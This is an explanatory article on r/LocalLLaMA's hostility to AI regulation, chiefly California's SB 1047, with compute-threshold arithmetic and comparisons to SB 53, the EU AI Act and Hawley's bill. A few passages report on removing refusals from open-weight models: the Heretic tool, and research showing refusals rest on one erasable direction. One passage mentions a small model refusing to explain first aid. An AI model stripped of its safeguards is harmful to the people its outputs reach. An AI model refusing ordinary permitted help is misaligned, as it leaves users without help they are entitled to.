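# r/LocalLLaMA's opposition to California's SB 1047 and other AI regulation

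## What is r/LocalLLaMA, and why do its members care about rules on model weights?

r/LocalLLaMA is a forum on Reddit for people who run language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on their own computers instead of through a company's website. It dates from March 2023. Its members trade models, software and advice about hardware, and nearly all of that activity depends on companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba publishing models that anyone may download. Laws that might make those companies stop have had a hostile reception there, among them SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 on the largest AI models.

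In *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), Lee, Howison and colleagues studied discussions on the forum up to January 2025 and found that members saw regulation as working against openness. One member they quote thought legislators "can't stop open source altogether, but they can heavily stifle it".

### Origins, size and activity

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the model files to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the files as a torrent, which let anyone copy them. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the leak gave small developers and the general public unprecedented access.

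The subreddit's earliest posts date from 10 March 2023. On the same day, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that runs models like LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. A day later, Willison (2023) wrote in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that LLaMA would probably prove that local models were feasible on consumer hardware. One of the first entries in *LocalLLaMA posts*, an archive on Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets, is a guide called "How to install LLaMA: 8-bit and 4-bit", with a score of 264 (upvotes minus downvotes).

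The leak seems to have prompted the forum's creation, though the evidence is mostly timing. In that fortnight, most people without Meta's approval could get something to install only through the leak. In the hobbyist's guide *AI Reddit*, ossirytk explicitly links the two. The forum soon expanded beyond that one model. Its organisers, announcing a chat server in a post archived on Hugging Face, called the name a "catchall" for news and discussion of local language models.

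Its present size is less certain. TokenFeed's *rlocalllama hits 500k users launches discord for the serious crowd* gives more than 500,000 members and its *rlocalllama deploys automod to fight the slop it helped create* gives about 300,000, but neither is dated. Lee and colleagues placed the forum in the top 1% of Reddit by size in April 2025. They also counted 61,408 different users who commented there between March 2023 and January 2025.

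Most of their posts are technical. Members compare models, shrink them to fit cheaper hardware, build applications and report what broke. They do some of this for fun. In April 2026, a post about running a tiny model on a 1998 iMac with 32 megabytes of memory reached a score of 1,483, according to AI Signal (2026), a newsletter that lists the titles and scores of popular AI discussions.

### Weights, open-weight models and fine-tuning

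A language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, its weights (or parameters), which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code.

Who can run a downloaded model depends on its size. At the usual two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes. Members routinely use a technique called quantization, which rounds the weights to about half a byte each. This shrinks the model to about 4 gigabytes, small enough for a mid-range graphics card, with a modest loss of quality. A model with 405 billion weights needs about 200 gigabytes even after quantization, which is far beyond most home machines.

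Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, on a much smaller set of examples, to change its style, its knowledge or its willingness to answer. Members come closest to being developers when they fine-tune models. Lee and colleagues followed one case in which a member released a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM but could not afford to make larger versions. Others donated computing time and produced them at 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters.

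Members disagree about whether a model should be called "open source" if its training data are secret. The same study found purists who insist on full replicability and pragmatists who answer that hardly anyone could afford to repeat the training. One pragmatist called the source of a language model "economically useless" compared with the finished weights. This disagreement matters less for regulation than it seems to, because both camps need the weights, and a rule that kept them private would take away the part that people can use at home.

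### Nobody can recall a published model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, copies sit on thousands of private disks. The developer cannot alter those copies, switch them off or find out how people use them. The forum's members and critics agree on this but draw opposite conclusions from it.

For members, running a model locally guarantees privacy and a version that changes only when they choose. Users of a hosted model send each request to a company's servers and get whatever version the company is running that day. Lee and colleagues quote a former ChatGPT user whose workflows broke "countless times" after unrequested updates, and describe a member working in therapy who needed a local model to protect patients' privacy.

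A thread from April 2026 makes the same complaint about Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Its title began "Anthropic admits to have made hosted models more stupid" and continued with the claim that this proved the importance of local, open-weight models. The newsletter AI Signal recorded a score of 1,264 in its 28 April issue. According to the newsletter, the thread followed a postmortem from Anthropic, and the complaint was that a provider can reduce a model's reasoning effort or clear its context without the user's consent. A model file on the user's own disk does not change in that way. The thread is good evidence of what members value, but not evidence that local models are better. The same issue summarised the experience of a developer who tried two leading local models for coding over several weeks, found them too unreliable for professional work and stayed with Claude.

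The evidence on cost is also mixed. One member in the study by Lee and colleagues calculated that processing 8 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 through the cheapest online service. Another calculated that an Apple laptop would have to run a small model continuously for six years to repay its price. In *Are local LLMs worth it?*, Hegghammer (2026) describes spending £1,500 on two used graphics cards, partly to analyse jihadi propaganda safely, and calls the effort "a bit of a failure". Hegghammer now mostly pays data centres to run open-weight models that are too big for any home, at a tenth to a twentieth of the price of the commercial flagships. Published weights are therefore useful even to people who have given up on running them at home, because any company may host the model and customers can switch hosts.

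Members who run models locally don't depend on OpenAI's servers, but they still rely on chips and software made by others. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) examined 7,681 accepted changes to llama.cpp and concluded that running models locally shifts control towards hardware makers, model distributors and a few core maintainers. Hugging Face absorbed llama.cpp in February 2026.

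The same permanence is the problem for regulators. A company that hosts a model can filter requests, close the accounts of users planning fraud, and fix safeguards that fail. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies people have already downloaded. Safeguards built into the model also offer little protection, because anyone who has the weights can edit them. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusals in the chat models they tested depend on a single direction in the model's internal activity, and that erasing it leaves a model that seldom refuses.

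Members openly remove refusals from models. The newsletter AI Signal reported that a thread titled "Heretic has FINALLY defeated GPT-OSS" scored 685 in March 2026. Heretic is a tool for removing refusals, and GPT-OSS is an open-weight model from OpenAI. The motives are often ordinary. Lee, Howison and colleagues mention horror stories and erotic role-play, and in April 2026 AI Signal described a test of a small Google model as an offline emergency guide, in which the model refused to explain first aid. But removing refusals also unlocks answers that the developer had better reasons to block.

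Members in the study's sample mostly thought that bad actors would exist with or without open models, and some predicted that a ban would push downloads from reputable sites to "a random torrent", where files are easier to tamper with. The second argument has some force, given how the forum began. The first is weak as it stands, because what matters for policy is how much a particular model adds to what a criminal can already do. That may be almost nothing for a small model and a good deal for a much stronger one. Opinion was also divided, with 14 remarks in the study's coding table that described high risk and 14 that described low risk, although the table's example of a high-risk remark is about companies selling AI companions, not published weights.

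Because the release of model weights can't be undone, a rule that takes effect afterward comes too late for the copies already made. Legislators who worry about open weights therefore focus on the developer before release.

### Who would a compute threshold reach?

Legislators then need a way to identify which developers and models a law covers. Several have used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, because it can be estimated before anyone knows what the model can do. The rules apply above a compute threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act and was 10^26 in SB 1047 and President Biden's executive order on AI.

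The standard estimate is

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 comes from the mechanics of training. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which is 2 operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change costs roughly twice as much again, another 4. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.)

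Take Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in a series that Meta published in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is nearly four times the lower threshold and a little over a third of the higher one.

Now take a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model of 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, which is a generous amount of text for a home project:

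6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^8 = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP.

This falls short of 10^26 by a factor of about 20 million. A graphics card that sustains 50 trillion operations per second would finish the job in a little over a day, but would need about 63,000 years to reach the threshold. Many hobbyists also freeze most of the weights while fine-tuning, which lowers the figure further. Training a small model from scratch also stays far below the threshold. AI Signal reported in April 2026 on a developer who had trained a model of 235 million parameters on a single consumer card. Even with 10 billion tokens of text, that would take about 1.4 × 10^19 operations.

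Most members' own computing would therefore never come near a threshold of this kind. To protect local use, Lee, Howison and colleagues recommend that regulators consider how people deploy a model as well as its training scale. But hobbyists are exempt under a test of training scale, and a test based on deployment could well reach the member who uses a small model in therapy.

Members of r/LocalLLaMA could lose their supply of new models, which they cannot build themselves. Lee and colleagues quote one member who wrote that building a good model is no longer something for "a garage or a small university lab". Existing downloads would survive any new law, but they become outdated quickly. Lee and colleagues also cite earlier research that found users moving from model to model as each new release beat the last. If legal duties or fear of liability persuaded Meta or Google to keep the next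 model on their own servers, members would feel the effect within months, even if no rule ever applied to them.

The same anxiety appears when no law is involved. In March 2026, a thread reported that Junyang Lin had left Qwen, Alibaba's model team. One commenter wrote "I think it's over" and recalled that Meta had gone quiet after its own change of staff, according to an archive on Hugging Face. Companies also stop publishing weights for commercial reasons, so it is hard to say how much any particular law would matter.

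### The evidence for what members think

Much of the forum's history is public. One copy of the post archive on Hugging Face covers April 2023 to the end of June 2025 and includes each post's title, text, date and score. The *LocalLLaMA-comments* dataset, also on Hugging Face, holds about 1.5 million comments made up to 3 March 2026. For later months, newsletter recaps record the titles and scores of popular threads.

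A thread's score is a rough measure of opinion because it reflects only the people who voted, who may have liked the thread or just found it funny. The thread about Anthropic scored 1,264, which made it very popular compared with the subreddit's median score of 12, as reported by AI Signal in early March 2026. But that score equals only about a quarter of one percent of the subreddit's 500,000 members. Scores also depend on when they were recorded. Nearly all of the newest comments in the archive have a score of 1, apparently because they were copied soon after they were posted.

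Lee, Howison and colleagues collected 52,518 posts but closely read only 134, which they chose for relevance and number of comments, so their sample is biased. Regulation came up 85 times in the part of the sample that dealt with openness and adoption, more often than all but three other subjects. It was therefore a common topic in those discussions, but not necessarily in the forum as a whole. They also note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young and male, and that 99% of this forum's contributors give no details about themselves in their user labels.

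There is no known survey of members' views on policy. Few of the threads about particular laws are available in full, and many survive only as a title, a date and a score. These can show that a complaint was popular, but whether it was right depends on what the law said.

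## What would SB 1047 have required, and did the objections fit the bill?

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the California Legislature kept amending it until the end of August. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August alone. Many people had formed their opinion of the bill by then. A large number of objections to an early version appeared after an apparently false rumour that the bill was on a fast track, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected them soon afterwards in *Q and A on proposed SB 1047*. Several of these objections fit that early text much better than the version that reached Governor Gavin Newsom.

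### The version of March 2024

The 20 March text of the bill, as analysed by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and models that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. It set no minimum cost. Before training a covered model, the developer would have had to decide whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", meaning that the model would make certain catastrophes significantly easier to cause. A developer that ruled this out would have had to certify that under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office. A developer that could not would have had further duties, including building a way to shut the model down.

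This was awkward for anyone who wanted to publish weights, because the definition included capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. The developer was therefore vouching, before the model existed, for what other people might turn it into. The bill excused honest mistakes if the developer reported them within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model, but no developer can stop people from using copies they have already downloaded.

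The California Chamber of Commerce called the arrangement a catch-22 because developers had to judge a model safe before training it but could not test it until it was trained. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) largely agreed. In June it proposed removing the exemption for models certified as safe and requiring every developer of a covered model to assess the risks instead.

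### What the Legislature passed

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, by 41 to 9 according to the Benton Institute's *California AI bill passes State Assembly, pushing AI fight to Newsom*, and the Senate approved the final text a day later. That text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It counted a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

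Since a model had to meet both the computing test and the cost test, the cost test would soon have been the only one that mattered. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, or $110 million on older rented chips. At the lower price, a developer could use 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP before spending $100 million. As computing became cheaper, the bill would have covered fewer models of any given size.

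Developers of covered models had duties at each stage:

- Before training, they had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. They had to publish the protocol with only limited redactions.
- Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
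- Afterwards, they had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, file an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior executive, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable gravity counted too. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have faced liability under the bill for a chatbot that repeated a chemistry textbook.

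In the August amendments, "reasonable care" replaced an earlier demand for "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce an unreasonably dangerous model. The legal question became whether the developer had behaved sensibly rather than whether it could vouch for the result. The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division, though they kept a supervisory board, according to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*. Anthropic had asked for several of the changes, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California AI Legislation*.

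Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill's main provisions. Developers faced civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. These penalties were capped at 10% of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that used $100 million in training compute. The Attorney General could also seek damages, and could ask for an injunction before any harm occurred.

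### The forum's threads on the bill

r/LocalLLaMA's own discussion of SB 1047 is poorly documented. AI News, a newsletter that summarises popular threads, covered the days around the veto in *not much happened today* (2024) and *Liquid Foundation Models* (2024). Neither recap lists a thread about the bill under r/LocalLLaMA, although the second reports the veto under other subreddits, Twitter and the chat service Discord. The forum's entries are about new models and hardware, apart from a thread asking whether European law had put Meta's latest model off limits.

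Members may have discussed the bill in threads that the selective recaps left out, but no known title, score or comment shows what the forum thought of it or whether anyone there defended it. Lee, Howison and colleagues recorded a broader distrust of regulation among members, which makes hostility to SB 1047 likely but doesn't show which of its provisions bothered them. The best-documented objections come from people writing elsewhere under their own names.

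### Would it have banned open-weight models?

In *California's proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk*, Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, called the bill an attack on open source. Ng argued that it regulated the technology instead of its applications and so would not make AI meaningfully safer. Ng supported a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography, a rule that punishes a misuse without restricting the model itself.

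Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research lab Answer.AI, raised a milder objection. Howard's *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) set aside whether Wiener's goals were right and argued that the bill's effects would be very different from those Wiener seemed to intend. Howard also pointed out that one of the strongest open models of the time, Llama 3 70B, came from a company within California's jurisdiction. On 8 August, a week before the last major round of amendments, Mozilla, the research group EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote to Wiener that they supported responsible development but had concerns about the bill "as currently written".

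Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported that Wiener told a sceptical audience at the startup accelerator Y Combinator, "I support open source". The Assembly committee denied that the bill created a licensing regime or banned models above a certain size, and it was right about the text. Neither version prohibited publishing weights as such, and a developer that had assessed a covered model and found no unreasonable risk could have released it for anyone to download.

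But the rule against releasing dangerous models would have been stricter in practice for open weights. A company that hosts a model can cite its control over users when it argues that the remaining risk is reasonable, but one that publishes the weights has to argue mostly from what the model itself can do. So it might have been legal to offer a model as a paid service but illegal to release the same model for download.

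That is a conditional ban, and whether it was a good idea depends on how likely such a model is. In June 2024 the committee thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. It also estimated that the most advanced models at the time reached roughly a tenth of the bill's compute threshold. The condition would therefore have affected future releases, not models that members had already downloaded.

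### A $12 million fine-tune and a $200 one

The fear that the bill would reach hobbyists had some basis in the March text, because a model could be covered for its performance alone. If training became ten times as efficient, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might match an older one trained with 10^26, so the clause could in time have caught startups and university labs. It was very unlikely to catch someone training at home on a graphics card. People who only fine-tuned someone else's model were mostly safe even then, because the pre-amendment text that the Assembly committee reviewed in June exempted derivative models from most duties.

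Under the final text the answer is clearer. Suppose that a developer has published the weights of a covered model and that a company spends $12 million fine-tuning it. The company passes the $10 million cost test. At Clark's $70 million per 10^26 FLOP, its money buys

(12 ÷ 70) × 10^26 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is below the 3 × 10^25 needed. The result is a derivative of the original model and not a new covered model, and the company does not take on a developer's duties. It would have had to spend about $21 million to do so. If the price of computing fell to $40 million per 10^26 FLOP, however, the same $12 million would buy exactly 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company would need its own safety protocol, auditor and signed statements.

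A hobbyist who spends $200 on the same model gets about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The bill's compute threshold is 100,000 times higher than that, and its cost threshold is 50,000 times higher than $200. As supporters wrote in *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*, anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no obligations under the bill.

The definition of a covered model derivative included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so, read literally, the hobbyist's version was neither a covered model nor a derivative. This may have been a drafting error, because cheap fine-tuning is a common way to remove safeguards. The original developer's safety protocol would still have had to explain how the developer tested for the risks of later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

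Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects objected in *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models* that unelected officials would decide which models developers had to report. The final bill let an agency adjust the compute thresholds with the approval of a nine-member board, which included one person from the open-source community. But those officials could not change the $100 million and $10 million minimums, so they could not extend the law to hobbyists.

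### Copies outside the developer's control

The early kill switch requirement alarmed people who publish model weights, since a developer cannot turn off a file on someone else's computer. The Chamber of Commerce argued that the requirement would impede the release of open models, and that the exceptions added by early June were too hard to interpret. Those exceptions limited the shutdown duty to machines held by the developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster, and exempted models obtained under a licence available to anyone. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* had already replied to the alarm by noting that the duty covered only copies in the company's possession.

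The final text defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered models and derivatives "controlled by" the developer. A developer could therefore have complied by being able to switch off its own servers. The Assembly committee had written in June that the open-source community could "rest easy" about an immutable kill switch in downloaded models.

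Two other duties were not limited to copies under the developer's control. Before release, the developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm, and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace a derivative's actions back to that derivative. A company that publishes weights can do little about either after release, and would have had to rely on the words "reasonable" and "possible" for protection. Critics of the shutdown duty would have had a better case against these two duties.

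### Would liability have stopped Meta from publishing?

This objection mattered most to people who depend on new open-weight models. Understanding AI reported that critics feared the added liability would discourage companies like Meta from releasing weights, which would hurt startups that cannot afford to train their own models.

Some of the best support for this objection came from the Assembly committee, which otherwise defended the bill. The committee noted that the original developer remained responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with about 30% as much compute as the original training. It doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across that range of fine-tuning. According to leaked specifications, GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after about 200,000. Thirty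 percent of 13 trillion is 3.9 trillion, roughly 20 million times the amount that starts to change a model's behaviour.

The later amendments addressed part of this objection. They required developers to take reasonable care instead of giving an assurance about the outcome. The bill also listed evidence for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, such as the quality of its safety protocol and how it compared with those of similar developers. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many of the changes were strict improvements, but conceded that some of the compromises weakened the bill's protections. Developers could already be liable without the bill, because California law makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care.

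A company deciding whether to give away a model would have weighed a modest commercial benefit against the cost of audits and paperwork and a small chance of a very large claim. A hosted model brings in revenue to offset these. It seems plausible that some releases above the threshold would have come later or not at all, but nobody can check because the bill was vetoed. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model Meta had published by then, was well below the threshold and would have been exempt.

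### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reported that the bill had met strong resistance in Silicon Valley, including from OpenAI. *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes parts of his veto message. In them, Newsom objected that a law aimed only at large models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a system and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one.

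The governor's first complaint is an argument for regulating more models. A law based on it could cover the 8- or 30-billion-parameter models that members of r/LocalLLaMA run at home, which SB 1047 did not cover because of its size threshold. The second complaint is closer to Ng's position, and a law based on it would put the burden on whoever uses a model in a setting such as a hospital. Opponents of the bill got the result they wanted, but local models would be worse off if a future legislature acted on the first complaint.

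There is no known evidence that the subreddit influenced the veto. In his letter after the veto, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng thanked the "experts, engineers, and activists" who had fought the bill. Some of them may have been members of the subreddit, but the documented pressure came from elsewhere. MultiState reported that lobbyists concentrated on Newsom and that California's members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill.

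### SB 53 and the labelling bills

Newsom signed another California AI bill, SB 53, in September 2025. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called it a weaker sequel to SB 1047. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 places the most requirements on developers that use an extraordinary amount of compute and have annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release. Developers that meet only the compute threshold must publish a shorter report.

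SB 53 requires developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks but sets no standard they must meet. It has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A company that publishes weights must also publish these explanations, but it does not have to prove that nobody can misuse the model. SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047 on the points that worried open-weight developers most.

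Bills about labelling AI-generated content have received much less publicity but have posed a more direct problem for open weights, because anyone who has a model's weights and code can stop it from adding watermarks. AB 3211, which the Assembly passed unanimously in 2024, would have required providers to watermark synthetic images, audio and video, and to make the watermarks as hard to remove as the technology allowed. An early version would have banned the distribution of some open-source systems, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

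The policy analyst Dean Ball, who criticised AB 3211 in *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*, thought it "flatly impossible" for creators of open-weight models to comply. Mowshowitz, who had defended SB 1047, called AB 3211 "stunningly terrible" after reading its text for *RTFB California's AB 3211*. The claim that a California bill would ban open models was therefore much closer to the truth for AB 3211, which never became law, than for SB 1047.

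A similar conflict arose over SB 1000 in 2026. The Build's *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* examined a draft that required providers who licensed a generative system to make licensees keep it compliant. A provider that learned an identifiable licensee had modified the system so that it no longer complied had to revoke that licensee's permission within 72 hours. Common open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, are irrevocable, so a developer that had used one could not withdraw permission. A coalition including the code-hosting site GitHub objected publicly. It is unclear whether SB 1000 passed, or with what wording, and no r/LocalLLaMA thread on it or on AB 3211 is known. The same article discusses AB 853, a related measure that imposes a duty on model-hosting websites, where most r/LocalLLaMA members get their models.

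## How did the subreddit respond to the Biden executive order, the EU AI Act and the Hawley bill?

There is little record of how r/LocalLLaMA responded to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the European Union's AI Act, or the bill Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 to separate American AI from China's. There is one known thread about European law and none about the executive order or Hawley's bill. All three measures affected, or threatened to affect, who could publish or download model weights. Members had much more to fear from Hawley's bill than from the other two, because it could have made it a crime to download a model.

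### The executive order of October 2023

Biden's order required companies to report to the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. They had to describe the training, say who held the weights and how the weights were protected, and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. The order didn't require anyone to get permission to train or publish a model, and it placed no duties on people who downloaded one.

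The order left open whether the government should restrict publication later. It told the Commerce Department to consult the public about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. These were broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk. Built-in safeguards did not exempt a model. An 8-billion-parameter model was too small to count, but a 70-billion-parameter one could have qualified if it was dangerous enough.

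NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency, asked for comments by 27 March 2024 and received 332. It concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that there was not enough evidence to determine whether restrictions were warranted, or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act, possibly by restricting access to models. NTIA also accepted many of the arguments r/LocalLLaMA's members make for local models, including that they let people keep their data private and that open weights spread control of the market beyond a few large developers.

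NTIA acknowledged a weakness in the recommendation, which was that evidence justifying a restriction might appear only after someone had released a dangerous model, too late if the weights are public. Monitoring therefore works best if dangerous abilities show up first in closed models, and NTIA proposed measuring how long open models take to catch up. Uren reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute had put the gap at four to seven months. A government that first saw a dangerous ability in a closed model would have about that long to decide what to do.

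President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duties. The government had not restricted any open-weight model under it.

### Would 10^26 FLOP have reached ordinary models?

A fixed threshold becomes easier to reach as hardware improves, so it could in principle eventually catch ordinary developers. The order allowed the Commerce Secretary to update the threshold. If it had stayed the same and graphics cards doubled in speed every two years, the time a home card needs to reach it would fall from 63,000 years today to about one year after 16 doublings, or 32 years. The threshold for biological models was much lower, at 10^23. A home card would need 63 years to reach it today and about one year after six doublings.

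Members depend more on models that companies train. For a model of 30 billion parameters, small enough to run at home, the usual formula gives

10^26 ÷ (6 × 3 × 10^10) ≈ 5.6 × 10^14 training tokens.

That is 560 trillion tokens, about 36 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's model would have crossed the threshold with 2.6 times as much text. The order would probably have covered the largest open-weight models within a few years, but models small enough to run at home much later, if ever. Developers of the models it covered would have had to file reports, but could still have published the weights.

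### What the EU AI Act asks of open models

The AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models, which include most language models of any size, began on 2 August 2025. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, noted that the Act explicitly recognises the value of open source and creates exemptions for it. Ordinarily, the provider of a general-purpose model must:

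- keep technical documentation for regulators,
- give information to companies that build on the model,
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and
- publish a summary of the training content.

A provider that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use, is exempt from the first two obligations but not the other two. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) also describes exemptions for models developed for research.

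Many open-weight models don't have a licence of this kind. In *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source*, Willison (2025) discussed a theory that Meta used the term "open source" partly because of the Act's special rules, although Llama's licence does not meet the standard definition. The licence would not qualify under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which exclude licences that restrict use according to the number of users, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission.

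The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Some home-sized models are already close to this threshold. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, released in April 2025, has 32.8 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens:

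6 × (3.28 × 10^10) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is about 70% of the threshold, and the model fits on a good gaming card after quantization. A successor of the same size trained on 51 trillion tokens would cross it. The worry about fixed thresholds is much more reasonable in Europe, although the duties would fall on Alibaba and not on the person running the model. The Commission can also amend the threshold, and a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

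### When does a fine-tuner become a provider?

Under the Commission's guidelines, members who publish fine-tuned models generally also become providers under the Act only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. A model of 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold for modifying it is about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A hobbyist who uses 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP to fine-tune it is below that threshold by a factor of about 50,000.

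When the original compute is unknown, the guidelines set the threshold for an ordinary model at a third of 10^23 FLOP, which is still about 7,000 times what the hobbyist used. Someone who exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification.

Running a model at home for personal purposes creates no duties either, because the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional activity. That exclusion would not cover the member from the first section who used a local model in therapy. Professional use can bring duties, depending on what the system does, even if the model runs on a laptop.

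Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Restricting a model's access to the market could stop a company from offering new downloads in Europe, but it would not delete copies people had already downloaded.

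### Did the Act keep models out of Europe?

In the one known thread, from September 2024, a member asked whether European law had put Meta's latest model off limits. The member had reason to ask, because Meta had just released Llama 3.2 under terms that denied individuals living in the EU and companies based there the rights to the versions that could interpret images.

The AI Act was probably not the main reason Meta withheld its multimodal models from the EU. Meta told Axios in July 2024 that it was doing so because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Axios reported that the problem was the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and training on Europeans' data, not the AI Act. Meta's releases support this. It withheld an image model with 11 billion parameters, far below the Act's systemic-risk threshold, but licensed Llama 3.1 405B, a text model well above the threshold, to Europeans.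 The Act's duties for such models were also almost a year away.

Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models is harder to interpret because it excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea without giving a reason. The AI Act may have contributed, but it does not apply in the United Kingdom or South Korea. Members who blamed European regulation in general for these gaps in availability had some grounds, but the case against the AI Act in particular is weak.

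### Hawley's bill and the American who downloads DeepSeek

On the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best public system. Hawley introduced his bill nine days later. In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), the senator objected to every "gig of data" flowing into Chinese AI and called for an end to subsidising Chinese innovation. The announcement also described DeepSeek as "data-harvesting". That complaint is reasonable for DeepSeek's app, which sends conversations to the company, but a copy of the model running offline doesn't send the company any data.

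The bill did not distinguish between the two. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would make it illegal, 180 days after enactment, to import AI "technology or intellectual property" developed or produced in China. The definition covers anything that could contribute to AI capabilities, including software. Individuals who wilfully broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million under the Export Control Reform Act. Civil penalties under the same law would not require wilfulness and can reach $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

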